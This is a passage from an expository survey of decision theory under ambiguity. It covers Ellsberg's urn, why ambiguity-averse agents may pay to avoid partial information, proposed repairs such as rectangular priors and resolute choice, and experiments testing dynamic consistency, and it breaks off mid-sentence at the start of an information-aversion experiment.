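In both cases the agent loses 3.33 because it can't commit. When it can bet on any colour, the information also gains it 3.33, which exactly offsets the loss. So an agent that seems indifferent to information may value it a good deal but not trust itself to use it.

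This account suggests that the agent could easily solve the problem by committing in advance. If it can place an irrevocable bet on red before it hears the answer, it has no reason to avoid the answer. Similarly, a statistician worried about how she will react to the data can write down her analysis plan and then look at all the data. The statistician in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison looks foolish partly because she could do this, whereas the agent in their tree can keep to its bet only by staying ignorant.

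Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the appeal to commitment and rejected it. They accept that a player in a game may have good reason to commit, because a commitment can change what an opponent does, and that a smoker may throw away her cigarettes, because she can't reason her craving away. But they argue that a set of priors is a model the agent made to help it think about uncertainty, so if the model leads the agent to refuse useful evidence, the agent can change the model.

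But the agent may not be able to do so honestly. If it replaced its set of priors with a probability of 1/3 for each colour, it would no longer want to switch bets, but it would have adopted those probabilities for convenience, without new evidence about the urn. It could instead keep its set of priors and stop judging bets by their worst case. Yet many theorists treat ambiguity aversion as a taste, and people can't usually drop a taste just because it loses them money.

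Al-Najjar and Weinstein respond to the appeal to taste by pointing out that the theorists who make it also present Ellsberg's choices as a rational response to poor information and don't want them classed with biases and mistakes. A rational response should survive reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that this one would, because an agent sophisticated enough to plan for every contingency would also notice its own inconsistency and be unlikely to remain ambiguity-averse. They suspect that Ellsberg's choices come from misapplying a sensible habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet may know the odds or be able to rig them, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. People then apply the same caution to an urn that nobody has rigged.

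Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a criterion of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 2001. An action is rational for someone if she doesn't regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision that gives her no new information. By this standard, the dispute depends partly on how people react to seeing the decision tree. Savage still wanted to make Ellsberg's choices after thinking them over, but he was considering single bets. Someone can be comfortable with those and still be embarrassed to find that she is paying not to know. The criterion may not give the result Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect, however, because it counts her choice as rational if she understands the tree and would still rather pay than lose her hedge.

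### Why is only partial information harmful?

An agent that learns the exact state can pick the option with the highest payoff in that state. This plan yields at least as high a payoff in every state as any plan the agent could have followed without the information. Anyone who prefers higher payoffs will therefore welcome complete information, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. The agent will also follow the plan after learning the state, because no ambiguity remains.

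The next table shows what several pieces of information are worth if the agent receives them before it bets and can't commit. It uses the earlier tree, where the agent bets on black or red and receives 10 on yellow in any case. The expected-utility maximiser in the last column thinks every composition of the urn is equally likely.

| What the agent learns | Value to the MEU agent | Value to the expected-utility maximiser |
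|---|---|---|
| Whether the ball is yellow | −3.33 | 0 |
| Whether the ball is black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Whether the ball is red | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| The exact colour | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| How many balls of each colour the urn holds | 0 | 0.85 |

Learning whether the ball is black is as good as learning its exact colour. If it is black, the agent bets on black. If it isn't, a bet on red pays 10 for certain, because yellow pays 10 anyway. Only learning whether the ball is yellow can leave the agent choosing between black and red without its hedge. If it then also learned whether the ball was red, it would know the exact colour and be better off by 3.33 than if it had learned nothing. So the value of information to this agent can fall at first and then rise as it learns more.

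### Avoiding news that requires no decision

Sometimes people avoid partial information even when they have nothing to decide. Li (2015), in *Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity*, describes Bob, an economics student on the job market. He has sent his applications and will know the outcome in March. Until then, he makes an effort to avoid online forums where people post which universities have invited candidates to interview. Nothing he reads there could improve his applications, so he can't be protecting a plan from his later self.

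Li explains such behaviour by giving up reduction, the assumption that an agent cares only about what it will receive in each state, and not about whether the news arrives at once or in stages. Without reduction, an agent no longer has to choose between consequentialism, dynamic consistency and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, and can keep all three. It values a bet by working backwards. It first finds what the bet would be worth after each possible answer, then values the prospect of receiving those amounts.

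Suppose an MEU agent with the widest set of priors for the urn already holds a bet against black, which pays 10 on red or yellow, and can't exchange it. If the agent will learn the colour all at once, it values the bet at 6.67. Now suppose it will first hear whether the ball is yellow. After "not yellow", the bet is worth 0, because the urn may hold no red balls. Before the answer, the agent also allows for there being no yellow balls, so it values the bet at 0 from the start. It has assumed no red balls at one stage and no yellow balls at another, although the urn holds 60 balls of those two colours.

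Li traces this to a property she calls Event Complementarity. Roughly, it means that a bet on a whole event is worth at least as much as separate bets on its parts. For this agent, the bet on red-or-yellow is worth 6.67, while separate bets on red and yellow are worth 0 each. More exactly, suppose the agent replaces a bet's payoffs within some event with a sure amount that it would find equally good after learning that the event had happened. Event Complementarity holds if this never makes the whole bet more attractive.

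She proves that, in her model, agents have this property exactly when they never prefer partial information to none while holding a fixed bet. Not all ambiguity-averse agents have it. All MEU agents do, and so do ambiguity-averse Choquet agents, but some agents with variational preferences are attracted to partial information about certain bets, and the results for the smooth model are mixed.

In Li's example of the smooth model, the agent thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 20 or 40 red balls, and penalises spread by averaging logarithms. If a winning bet pays 10, expecting to hear whether the ball is yellow lowers the value of the agent's bet against black from 6.67 to 6.59 but raises the value of its bet on red from 3.14 to 3.24. This agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices, so Ellsberg's pattern alone doesn't show that someone will dislike partial information.

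In both Li's model and Siniscalchi's, an MEU agent that can bet on black or red, and gets 10 if the ball is yellow, would give up as much as 10/3 not to learn whether it is yellow. Siniscalchi's agent would pay to avoid changing its bet, and would accept the news if it could commit to red. Li's agent gains nothing from committing to red, because that plan is worth 0 to it once it expects the news. Li points out that researchers can therefore tell the models apart by whether the agent ever prefers to have fewer options, which only Siniscalchi's does.

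Dropping reduction also weakens the defence against Al-Najjar and Weinstein. If only the final payoffs matter, the agent who can't exchange its bet against black is wrong to pay anything to avoid hearing the answer, since hearing it changes none of those payoffs. Yet Li's agent would pay almost 6.67. She can reply that waiting with half the news is unpleasant in itself, and Bob might agree. But then the information isn't free in Good's sense, because receiving it makes the wait unpleasant.

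### Rules that allow an agent to refuse evidence but don't require it

Bradley and Steele believe that evidence can make it reasonable to hold imprecise probabilities, so they look for a decision rule that doesn't force such an agent to avoid information. They start from three claims that can't all be true:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- Having imprecise probabilities is not irrational.
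- Every plausible decision rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

They keep the last two and weaken the first. They think a rule may sometimes allow an agent to avoid free evidence but should never require the agent to do so.

MEU fails even this weaker test, as the example of the two urns with 10 marbles each showed. Maximality, one of the rules that let an agent refuse both of Elga's bets, passes it. Bradley and Steele prove this by applying Good's theorem to each committee member. Whatever the answer, maximality permits the option that Mrs Black likes best, so she can't rule out that the committee will follow her wishes throughout. By Good's theorem, she would consider that at least as good as not learning. She therefore can't be sure that ignorance is better, and neither can any other member. The same is true of E-admissibility.

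The result depends on leaving the agent's later choices open. Bewley's agent would turn down the bet whichever urn it learned about, and end up with 0. It would do better under every prior if it paid a small fee to stay uninformed and took the bet.

| Rule | After learning which urn | Paying a fee below 1 not to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one prior | takes the bet if its expected payoff is positive | never allowed |
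| MEU | refuses the bet | required |
| Maximality, E-admissibility | may take or refuse the bet | allowed but not required |
| Bewley, keeping what it has | refuses the bet | required |

Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better than maximality at ruling out paying for ignorance. If they are right, every such rule will sometimes allow an agent to pay for it.

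But maximality lets the agent in the example pay any fee below 1.5 not to learn which urn the coin picked, although the bet it keeps by doing so is worth only 1. If it pays 1.4, its expected payoff is −0.4 under every prior, whereas it would have 0 if it heard the answer and refused the bet. The rule allows the payment because Mrs Black fears that the committee will do the opposite of what she wants after each answer, refusing the bet after X and taking it after Y. She values that plan at −0.5, which is worse than −0.4.

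An MEU agent does well with Elga's two bets because it can predict its own second choice. In the urn example, it must pay not to know because it can predict its later choice there too. Under maximality, the agent can't predict its later choice, so it never has to pay, but it also can't rely on itself to take Elga's second bet.

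## Can a different way of updating or planning remove the problem?

In Ellsberg's urn, the trouble comes from learning that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow pays 10 whichever bet the agent makes, an MEU agent with the widest set of priors plans to bet on red but switches to black after hearing this news. Sophistication doesn't solve the problem, because a sophisticated agent foresees the switch and pays to prevent it. Several economists and philosophers have looked for a better solution. Some change the agent's priors or how it updates them, some have it stick to its plan, and others change the standard for calling it inconsistent.

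### Priors built to fit the news

Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003) changes the set of priors the agent starts with. The agent knows in advance what it will learn and when, so it can build this set one step at a time. For the urn, it needs one range of probabilities for the news and another for its beliefs afterwards. With the widest set of priors, the probability that the ball isn't yellow runs from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability that it's black given that it isn't yellow.

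In the original set these two numbers are linked. If the urn holds no red balls, "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3 and black is then certain. If it holds no yellow balls, "not yellow" is certain and black then has a probability of 1/3. The product is 1/3 either way, as it should be for an urn with 30 black balls out of 90. A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every combination of an admissible probability for the news with an admissible belief after the news, even when the two come from different priors. The lowest probability of black is then

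1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9,

and the highest is 1 × 1 = 1.

In a triangle where each point represents an assignment of probabilities to the three colours, the original set is a line segment, because black is fixed at 1/3. The rectangular set is a four-sided area containing that segment. Two of its sides are parallel and limit the probability of yellow. The other two lie on rays from the yellow corner and limit the odds of black against red.

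The next table compares the agent's valuations before and after it enlarges its set in this way, for the widest set and for one that allows 20 to 40 red balls.

| Act | Red 0 to 60, original | Red 0 to 60, rectangular | Red 20 to 40, original | Red 20 to 40, rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (black) | 3.33 | 1.11 | 3.33 | 2.38 |
| f2 (red) | 0 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| f3 (black or yellow) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
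| f4 (red or yellow) | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 5.33 |

The agent now prefers f3 to f4, so it plans to bet on black, and it still wants to after updating prior by prior on the news. Epstein and Schneider proved that, in general, an agent that follows MEU at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. They regard this as the counterpart of the familiar result that expected-utility maximisers are dynamically consistent exactly when they use Bayes' rule.

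But the agent has lost its preference for f4 over f3, one of the two preferences that made it ambiguity-averse. The bets with unknown odds keep their old values, while the bets with known odds lose some or all of theirs. The agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are black, yet it must act as if the number could be as low as 10 or as high as 90. No urn that fits the description could contain either number. The lower figure, 1/9 of the balls, comes from multiplying the probability of "not yellow" in an urn without red balls by the probability of black in an urn without yellow ones.

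Rectangular sets make more sense when the two steps involve separate sources of ambiguity. Suppose a ball from one urn decides whether a game continues, and a ball from a second urn, filled by someone else, decides who wins. The agent has no reason to think that an unfavourable first urn goes with a favourable second one, so it can reasonably allow for every combination. But in Ellsberg's urn, red and yellow share the same 60 balls, so fewer of one means more of the other. The problem is worse with the fair coin and the sealed box. An agent that expects to hear whether heads goes with a marble would need a rectangular set in which the probability of heads runs from 0 to 1, so it would value a bet on a fair coin at nothing even before hearing anything.

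A set of priors that is rectangular for one question is also not generally rectangular for another. Suppose the agent whose set is rectangular for "yellow or not" can also bet on a wheel with a known 1/3 chance of winning. It values a bet on the wheel at 3.33 and a bet on red at 0. It values a bet against the wheel at 6.67 and a bet against red at 3.33. The agent is therefore still ambiguity-averse. By Elga and Gustafsson's proof, a seller can reverse one of its preferences by revealing whether the bets on the wheel and on red have the same result. The agent could build a new set that is rectangular for that question, but it would then have to stop assigning the wheel a precise 1/3 chance, and its priors would depend on which question it expected someone to answer.

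Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the theory avoids reversals by excluding the kinds of news that cause them, even though there is nothing odd about learning that a ball isn't yellow. They think a theory of rational choice should specify what the agent is to do with whatever information it has. Epstein and Schneider defend dynamic consistency as intuitive in a wide range of situations, but not in all of them. In a passage Hill quotes about the urn, they conclude that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic".

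### Updating that depends on the plan

In 2007 the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed keeping the initial set of priors and changing the update rule. When their agent receives news, it discards the priors that would make it abandon its plan and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein worked this out for the urn. When yellow pays 10, priors with few red balls lead the agent to reject red. If it discards every prior with fewer than 15 red balls, the probability of red after "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Both bets are worth 3.33, so the agent no longer prefers to switch. If it discards every prior with fewer than 20, it strictly prefers to keep its plan. When yellow pays 0, the agent plans to bet on black. Prior-by-prior updating already supports that plan, so the agent discards nothing.

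| | Yellow pays 10 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | red | black |
| Red balls the agent allows for after "not yellow" | 20 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Value of betting on black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Value of betting on red | 4.00 | 0 |

The agent has seen the same urn and heard the same news in both columns, yet in only one does it take seriously the possibility that the urn holds no red balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine asking it why. It first chose red because red and yellow together had known odds, but it now knows that yellow has been ruled out. If its priors represented how little it knew about the urn, Al-Najjar and Weinstein see no justification for discarding some of those priors after one history and not after the other.

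The surviving priors depend on the available options as well as on the yellow payoff. Suppose yellow pays 10 and the agent can also take a sure 8 if the ball isn't yellow. Its best plan is now to take the 8, and it can stick to that plan without discarding any priors. If it discards no more than it must, it keeps the whole set and ranks black above red, whereas it ranked red above black when the sure 8 wasn't available.

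Al-Najjar and Weinstein also call the rule circular. People normally update their beliefs to decide what to do, but this agent must know what it will do before it can update. In practice, following the rule means making the best plan it can and sticking to it. An expected-utility maximiser can instead wait for the news and work out a response to that news alone. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, but the maximiser needs to consider only the one it receives.

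These complaints are weaker objections to the behaviour than to the idea that discarding priors is a change in belief. One could treat discarding priors as a way to carry out a plan, and keep the original set as the record of what the agent knows about the urn. Alignment researchers have also devised an updating rule for sets of priors that lets payoffs the agent can no longer receive affect later choices without discarding any priors.

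### Is it really the sunk cost?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use their sunk-cost example against any agent that keeps its plan in this way. If raising the yellow payoff from 0 to 10 costs 3, the agent pays and then bets on red, but if it costs 4, the agent doesn't pay and bets on black. They attribute the difference to the sunk cost.

In the example, however, the cost and the yellow payoff change together. If we vary them separately, the cost alone never changes the bet. The plan to bet on red is worth 3.33 more than the plan to bet on black if yellow pays 10, and 3.33 less if yellow pays 0, whether the agent has lost 0, 3 or 5.

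This separation works because MEU satisfies what Al-Najjar and Weinstein call additive invariance, meaning that adding the same amount of utility to every payoff doesn't change how the agent ranks acts. Variational preferences also have this property, but the smooth model has it only for certain curves. For an agent without it, a cost can change the ranking directly, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein count as a simpler case of the same fault.

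Siniscalchi's view that a theorist can keep any two of the three properties also answers the example, because the example is a problem only for an agent that has given up consequentialism. His consistent planner has kept it, so after "not yellow" it bets on black regardless of what it has paid and what yellow would have paid. It also foresees that paying a cost S would leave it with f3 − S, worth 3.33 − S, while not paying would leave it with f1, worth 3.33. It therefore never pays a positive cost and never has one to honour. But it is open to the other objection, because it will pay not to hear the news.

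For agents that keep their plans, "sunk cost" is therefore a misleading name for the problem. A payoff that the agent can no longer receive determines how the agent bets, which is a fault if and only if rationality requires consequentialism.

### Keeping to the plan regardless

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent can update all its priors, see that black now has the better worst case, and still bet on red because that was the plan.

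Resolute choice does well against Elga and Gustafsson's pump. The agent there holds f4 minus 1 and can pay 1 more to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. If it refuses to pay, it hears the answer and can swap its bet for f3. A resolute agent refuses to pay. It can still plan to swap if the ball is yellow, since f3 then pays 10 and its current bet pays 9, and to keep its bet otherwise.

| | Black | Red | Yellow |
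|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated: pays and keeps f4 − 2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Resolute: listens and swaps only on yellow | −1 | 9 | 10 |

The resolute agent ends up ahead by at least 1 in every state. But suppose the ball isn't yellow. The agent now holds a bet that loses 1 on black and pays 9 on red, which it currently values at −1. It could swap this for a bet that pays 10 on black and nothing on red, which it values at 3.33. Since the agent has made no promise to anyone and no opponent is watching, critics ask why it should turn down the bet it now prefers merely because it earlier decided to.

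One reply from defenders of resolute choice is that the objection misdescribes what the agent prefers. The valuations of −1 and 3.33 show how the agent would rank the two bets if it had come across them without a plan. The agent does have a plan, and all things considered it prefers to complete that plan. This reply removes the conflict with the agent's present preference, but only by letting the past shape that preference, which means giving up consequentialism.

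The second reply is that, as the table shows, an agent that can keep to its plan gets more whatever colour comes up. That is a strong reason to want to be such an agent when the seller first appears. The dispute is over whether it is also a reason to keep the bet after hearing "not yellow", since the agent has already saved the fee by then.

Sticking to a plan is easier to justify when the agent still cares about chances that have already been resolved. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who writes with Steele) and Stefánsson consider someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets something they can't share. Once the coin has landed, she might wonder why she shouldn't toss it again, if tossing it was fair the first time. But a second toss would give the first loser an overall chance of three quarters and the first winner only one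 quarter. Honouring the first result preserves the equal chances she gave them.

Bradley and Stefánsson find nothing similar in the urn. The agent chose red because red-or-yellow had a known two-thirds chance, and betting on red after the news doesn't restore that chance. They think a resolute agent would be refusing to take account of a change in its information. That overstates the case, because the agent foresaw this news and took it into account when choosing its response. It refuses only to re-evaluate that response once the news arrives. An expected-utility maximiser gets the same answer before and after the news, so it never has to decide which evaluation takes priority.

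### What does the agent expect to hear?

Hill replies that the conflict may not exist, because the agent may expect situations that a theorist's decision tree leaves out. His numerical example concerns the start-up investor, and its structure applies directly to the urn.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it will hear nothing before it bets. It gives a probability between 1/12 and 1/6 to hearing that the ball is yellow, and the remaining probability to hearing that it isn't. If it hears nothing, it keeps its original set of priors, and if it hears "not yellow", it updates that set in the usual way. To value an act, it finds the lowest expected payoff in each of the three cases, then averages these using the probabilities of the cases that give the lowest result. f1 is then worth 2.78, f2 0, f3 3.89 and f4 5.28, so the agent has both of Ellsberg's preferences.

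When yellow pays 10, the agent prefers to bet on red if it hears nothing and on black if it hears "not yellow". It can plan to do this and will carry out the plan, which is worth 6.11, more than betting on either colour alone. Hill concludes that dynamic consistency, consequentialism and ambiguity aversion can coexist.

They can, but this agent still has a milder form of the drawback of rectangular sets. Its overall probability for black now runs from 5/18 to 17/36, as if the urn might hold anywhere from 25 to about 42 black balls. The agent keeps its preference for known odds only because it probably won't hear the troublesome news. If it becomes certain that it will learn only whether the ball is yellow, Hill's theorem requires a rectangular set, and the agent loses Ellsberg's preferences.

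Hill takes this as a defence of rectangular sets. An economist who finds that someone's priors aren't rectangular should first check whether that person has the same tree in mind. This is sensible advice for modelling an investor, but Elga and Gustafsson's agent knows which tree it faces.

#### When would Hill's agent refuse information?

Hill applies the same idea to paying for ignorance. The usual argument uses one set of priors to evaluate both listening and not listening. He objects that choosing to listen changes what the agent expects to believe, and so may change what it believes now. He compares this to buying insurance, where someone choosing a policy should use the probability of damage under that policy, since being insured might make her less careful.

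He then proves that a dynamically consistent MEU agent will welcome a piece of information, whatever bets are on offer, if and only if every prior it would have after agreeing to listen is also one it would have after refusing.

In his example, the investor expects to learn whether the drug's performance is regular, and the probability that it is regular is 1/3. Someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. She can choose a bet that pays 10 if performance is regular or one that pays 10 if it is good. If she refuses the offer and decides at once, her best bet is worth 3.33.

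- If the offer adds to what she already expects to learn, she will know the exact performance. She puts the probability of bad performance between 2/9 and 4/9, so listening is worth 5.56, and she accepts.
- If the offer replaces what she expected to learn, she will know only whether the performance is bad. She puts the probability of that between 1/5 and 3/5, so listening is worth 1.33, and she refuses.

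Hill concludes that an ambiguity-averse agent refuses a piece of information only when it has an opportunity cost, because accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to receive. The second case fits this description well. The investor keeps the better of two reports, which does not seem irrational.

It fits Ellsberg's urn less well. Suppose the agent will hear nothing if it refuses to listen, and keeps the probability of black at exactly 1/3. To welcome the news whatever bets are on offer, it must have a rectangular set of priors after agreeing to listen, and every prior in that set must still give black a probability of 1/3. The probability of "not yellow" times the probability of black given "not yellow" must then equal 1/3 for every combination of the two, which is possible only if each has a single value. So the agent must settle on one exact distribution as soon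 as it agrees to listen, before learning anything about the urn.

Hill shows that ambiguity aversion doesn't always lead an agent to refuse information. In the case that started the dispute, though, his agent can guarantee that it will accept the news only by becoming an expected-utility maximiser. Otherwise, some choice of bets will make it refuse, even though no other information was on its way. It is hard to defend the refusal by saying that the news takes away the agent's knowledge of the odds of black, because the agent would still know that the urn holds 30 black balls.

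### Are two plans equally good if they pay the same?

The argument against the ambiguity-averse agent treats the plan "bet on red if the ball isn't yellow" as equivalent to act f4, because the two pay the same in every state. This assumption is called reduction, and Li's model drops it. Bradley and Stefánsson recommend dropping it for the urn as well. In their view, the agent should plan to bet on black if it knows it will be told whether the ball is yellow, and prefer f4 to f3 if it knows it won't be. The agent then never abandons a plan, because it plans differently in the two situations.

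Their reason lies in how the news affects the chances of winning.

| Bet | Chance of winning before any news | Chance after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| f1 (black) | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| f2 (red) | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| f3 (black or yellow) | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| f4 (red or yellow) | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |

Before the news, f1 and f4 have known odds, but afterwards no bet does. An agent that preferred those two acts because their odds were known no longer has that reason to prefer them, and Bradley and Stefánsson think it is right for its preferences to change.

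They trace the preference for known odds to the value of chances. On their account, a half-chance of a prize can be worth more than half as much as the prize, and each further increase in the chance adds less. This gives a reason for the curve in the smooth model, which their account otherwise matches. Suppose a chance is worth its square root, so that a certain win is worth 1 and a half-chance about 0.71. An agent that thinks an ambiguous bet is equally likely to be a sure win or a sure loss values it at 0.5, and so prefers the known half-chance.

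The reason applies only if the chances themselves change. Bradley and Stefánsson use "chance" to mean an objective probability, not the agent's degree of belief. In their version of the urn, a random process first selects either the yellow balls or a mixture of the other two colours. If it selects the mixture, someone then draws a ball from it. In the usual version, someone draws the ball first and then says whether it is yellow. The ball's colour is fixed before the announcement, so the objective chance that it is black is arguably already 0 or 1, and the news changes only what the agent knows. The same is true of a coin that has already landed. A defender who wants to cover these cases needs a notion of chance that depends on the agent's evidence, which is harder to separate from degrees of belief.

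#### Chances as part of the outcome

Dropping reduction doesn't stop the agent from paying to avoid information, because it still prefers known odds and would still lose them by learning the news. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this but deny that it counts against the agent. They argue that if it is reasonable to care about chances, it is also reasonable to avoid news that changes them, and that critics who treat this avoidance as proof of irrationality assume what they need to show.

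A defender can go further and include chances in the description of outcomes. Winning 10 after holding a known two-thirds chance would then be a different outcome from winning 10 after holding an unknown one. Elga and Gustafsson's agent, which pays 1 to keep f4 minus 2, would no longer end up with less of the same thing in every state, because it would have bought known odds for 1.

This reply fully blocks the charge of domination, but it could do the same for almost any behaviour. An agent with cyclic preferences could say that holding A after giving up C is a different outcome from holding A after giving up B. So the defender must explain why the description of an outcome should include chances but not an agent's trading history. The defender has a good explanation when fairness is at stake, because people care about having had a fair chance even when they lose. It is much less obvious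 that someone betting on a ball for money gains anything from having known the odds, once the bet is settled.

Bradley and Stefánsson point out a related danger for consequentialism. An agent can formally satisfy this condition if its outcomes include enough of the past, but they doubt that this respects the condition's purpose.

#### The recursive smooth model

Sujoy Mukerji, who helped develop the smooth model, has defended its recursive form against Al-Najjar and Weinstein. In this form, the agent works backwards. It uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible make-ups of the urn, finds what each plan would be worth after each piece of news, and then applies the same curve to those values at the start. The agent is dynamically consistent by construction and ignores payoffs in states it has ruled out.

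The smooth-model agent in this example thinks the urn is equally likely to hold no red balls or no yellow ones, and it averages square roots. After learning "not yellow", it values a bet on black at 4.67 and a bet on red at 3.75. The recursive form uses these values to evaluate the agent's options at the start.

| Plan when yellow pays 10 | Agent learns the colour all at once | Agent first hears "yellow or not" |
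|---|---|---|
| Bet on red (f4) | 6.67 | 5.64 |
| Bet on black (f3) | 6.22 | 6.32 |

The agent prefers f4 when no partial news is due and f3 when it is due. So Mukerji is right that an ambiguity-averse agent can be consistent within each tree, even though it has Ellsberg's preferences when it bets without news. It does this by ranking the same payoffs differently depending on when the news arrives. But it would still pay a small enough fee not to hear whether the ball is yellow, because it values f4 without the news more than f3 with the news.

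Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, asked when the smooth model can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Their condition resembles Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity, so switching to the smooth model doesn't remove the need to fit the agent's beliefs to the news.

Working backwards also restricts how ambiguity aversion can vary with wealth. The agent that averages square roots values a bet on red at 1.67, so it would swap the bet for a sure 2. If it first received a sure 10, it would value the 10 and the bet together at 13.12 and refuse to swap them for a sure 12, so it becomes bolder as it gets richer. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, for choices about consumption over time, recursive preferences imply constant absolute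 ambiguity aversion if they satisfy the standard dynamic version of monotonicity. That version roughly says that a plan with better results in every state is better. Under constant absolute ambiguity aversion, adding a sure amount to all of an agent's payoffs doesn't make it bolder. So a recursive agent that does become bolder must violate that version of monotonicity.

### What each repair keeps and gives up

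The last column concerns an agent that holds f4 with a small penalty attached, as in Elga and Gustafsson's pump.

| Repair | Keeps | Gives up | Pays a small fee not to hear "yellow or not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular priors | Dynamic consistency and consequentialism | The preference for f4 over f3, and the exact odds of black | No, because it prefers f3 from the start |
| Updating that depends on the plan | Both of Ellsberg's preferences and the original plan | Consequentialism, and beliefs that depend only on evidence | No |
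| Resolute choice | Both of Ellsberg's preferences, the original plan and prior-by-prior updating | Choosing by present valuations alone | No |
| Hill's envisaged contingencies | Consequentialism, and consistency with what the agent expects to hear | Ellsberg's preferences, if the agent is sure to hear only this news | Possibly, unless agreeing to listen adds no new priors |
| Dropping reduction, including the recursive smooth model | Consequentialism, consistency within each tree, and Ellsberg's preferences when no news is due | Equal treatment of plans with equal payoffs | Yes |
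| Counting chances as part of outcomes | Both of Ellsberg's preferences, with no dominated choice | A clear test of whether the agent has lost anything | Yes, but it regards the fee as the price of known odds |

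## Do ambiguity-averse people refuse information or abandon their plans?

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences has to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism once it learns that the ball isn't yellow. Theorists disagree about which it should give up. Experimenters have studied which one people actually give up, and whether ambiguity-averse people also turn down information.

### Keeping the bet or switching

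Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, gave 90 people in Mannheim four choices between bets on a small version of Ellsberg's urn. The urn held 10 black balls and 20 that were red or yellow (in the colours used so far), and each winning bet paid €4. The first two choices were Ellsberg's own, between f1 (black) and f2 (red), and between f3 (black or yellow) and f4 (red or yellow). For the other two, the experimenters asked what people would choose from each pair if they learned that the ball wasn't yellow.

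Once yellow is ruled out, f3 is the same bet as f1, and f4 is the same bet as f2. A consequentialist will therefore back the same colour in both of the later choices, whereas a dynamically consistent person will repeat the first two answers. Six people reported having no preference in at least one choice, and the experimenters set them aside. Of the other 84, 46 were ambiguity-averse, and this is how they answered after the news:

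| Choices after "not yellow" | People | Dynamically consistent? | Consequentialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 and f4 (same as before) | 6 | yes | no |
| f1 and f3 (black both times) | 29 | no | yes |
| f2 and f4 (red both times) | 6 | no | yes |
| f2 and f3 (both reversed) | 5 | no | no |

Of the 46 people, 40 broke dynamic consistency and 11 (24%) broke consequentialism. The design partly produces this contrast, because someone answering at random would break dynamic consistency three times out of four and consequentialism only half the time. The consequentialism result is more informative, because 24% is well below the half expected from random answers.

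The 29 people who chose black both times behaved as MEU with prior-by-prior updating predicts. The six who chose red both times fit maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors under which the news was most probable. Someone who follows this rule and hears "not yellow" concludes that the urn held no yellow balls, and so believes that red outnumbers black two to one.

The people in Mannheim only imagined hearing the news. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) gave real news to 157 people in Rotterdam. A bag held 200 numbered cards in the same colours as before. Of the 100 even-numbered cards, 33 were black and 67 were red or yellow in unknown proportion. The odd-numbered cards had exactly the same mix. Each person picked one winning colour for odd cards and one for even cards, with a prize of €10.

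This allowed people to hedge. Someone who picked red for odd and yellow for even had 67 winning cards, whatever the mix of red and yellow, while someone who picked black for both had 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let everyone choose a colour again. The announcement removed the hedge, since red alone could have anywhere from almost no winning cards to 67 in 100, whereas black still had 33. To test consequentialism, the experimenters compared this second choice with a choice from a separate bag that had the same proportions but no earlier stage.

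Of the 51 ambiguity-averse people, 47% broke dynamic consistency and 26% broke consequentialism. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 who had hedged at first, of whom 17 switched to black after the announcement and only four kept their colour. Among hedgers who were ambiguity-neutral, meaning their choices in the basic Ellsberg problems fit a single probability distribution, only two (10%) switched to black. Ambiguity-averse people therefore seem to change their bets as the theory predicts, although this comparison rests on a small group.

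Nineteen of the 51 ambiguity-averse people seemed to satisfy both conditions, which should be impossible under the theory. Eighteen of these had picked black for both odd and even from the start, so they had no hedge to lose. They had also given up one winning card in 200, worth about 5 cents. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect they used a mental shortcut, because it is easier to see that black has known odds than that red and yellow together do. If these people aren't counted as dynamically consistent, the share of ambiguity-averse people who are consistent falls to 17.6%.

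Ambiguity-averse people violated consequentialism slightly more often than ambiguity-neutral people did (26% against 21%), but they violated dynamic consistency more than twice as often (47% against 21%). Some of the violations in both groups are probably errors, but ambiguity aversion is associated with the additional switching from plans.

The Rotterdam participants didn't know when they first chose that an announcement and a second choice would follow. We therefore can't infer from the results whether they would have been naive, sophisticated or resolute if they had known, which a seller would need to know to use a money pump on them.

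### Giving up 50 cents to bet without knowing the colour

In theory, partial information can have a negative value for someone who dislikes ambiguity, a possibility that Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, also derive. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, looked for this effect in 115 people in Heidelberg in late 2019. They used two urns, U and K, which people knew to have the same description:

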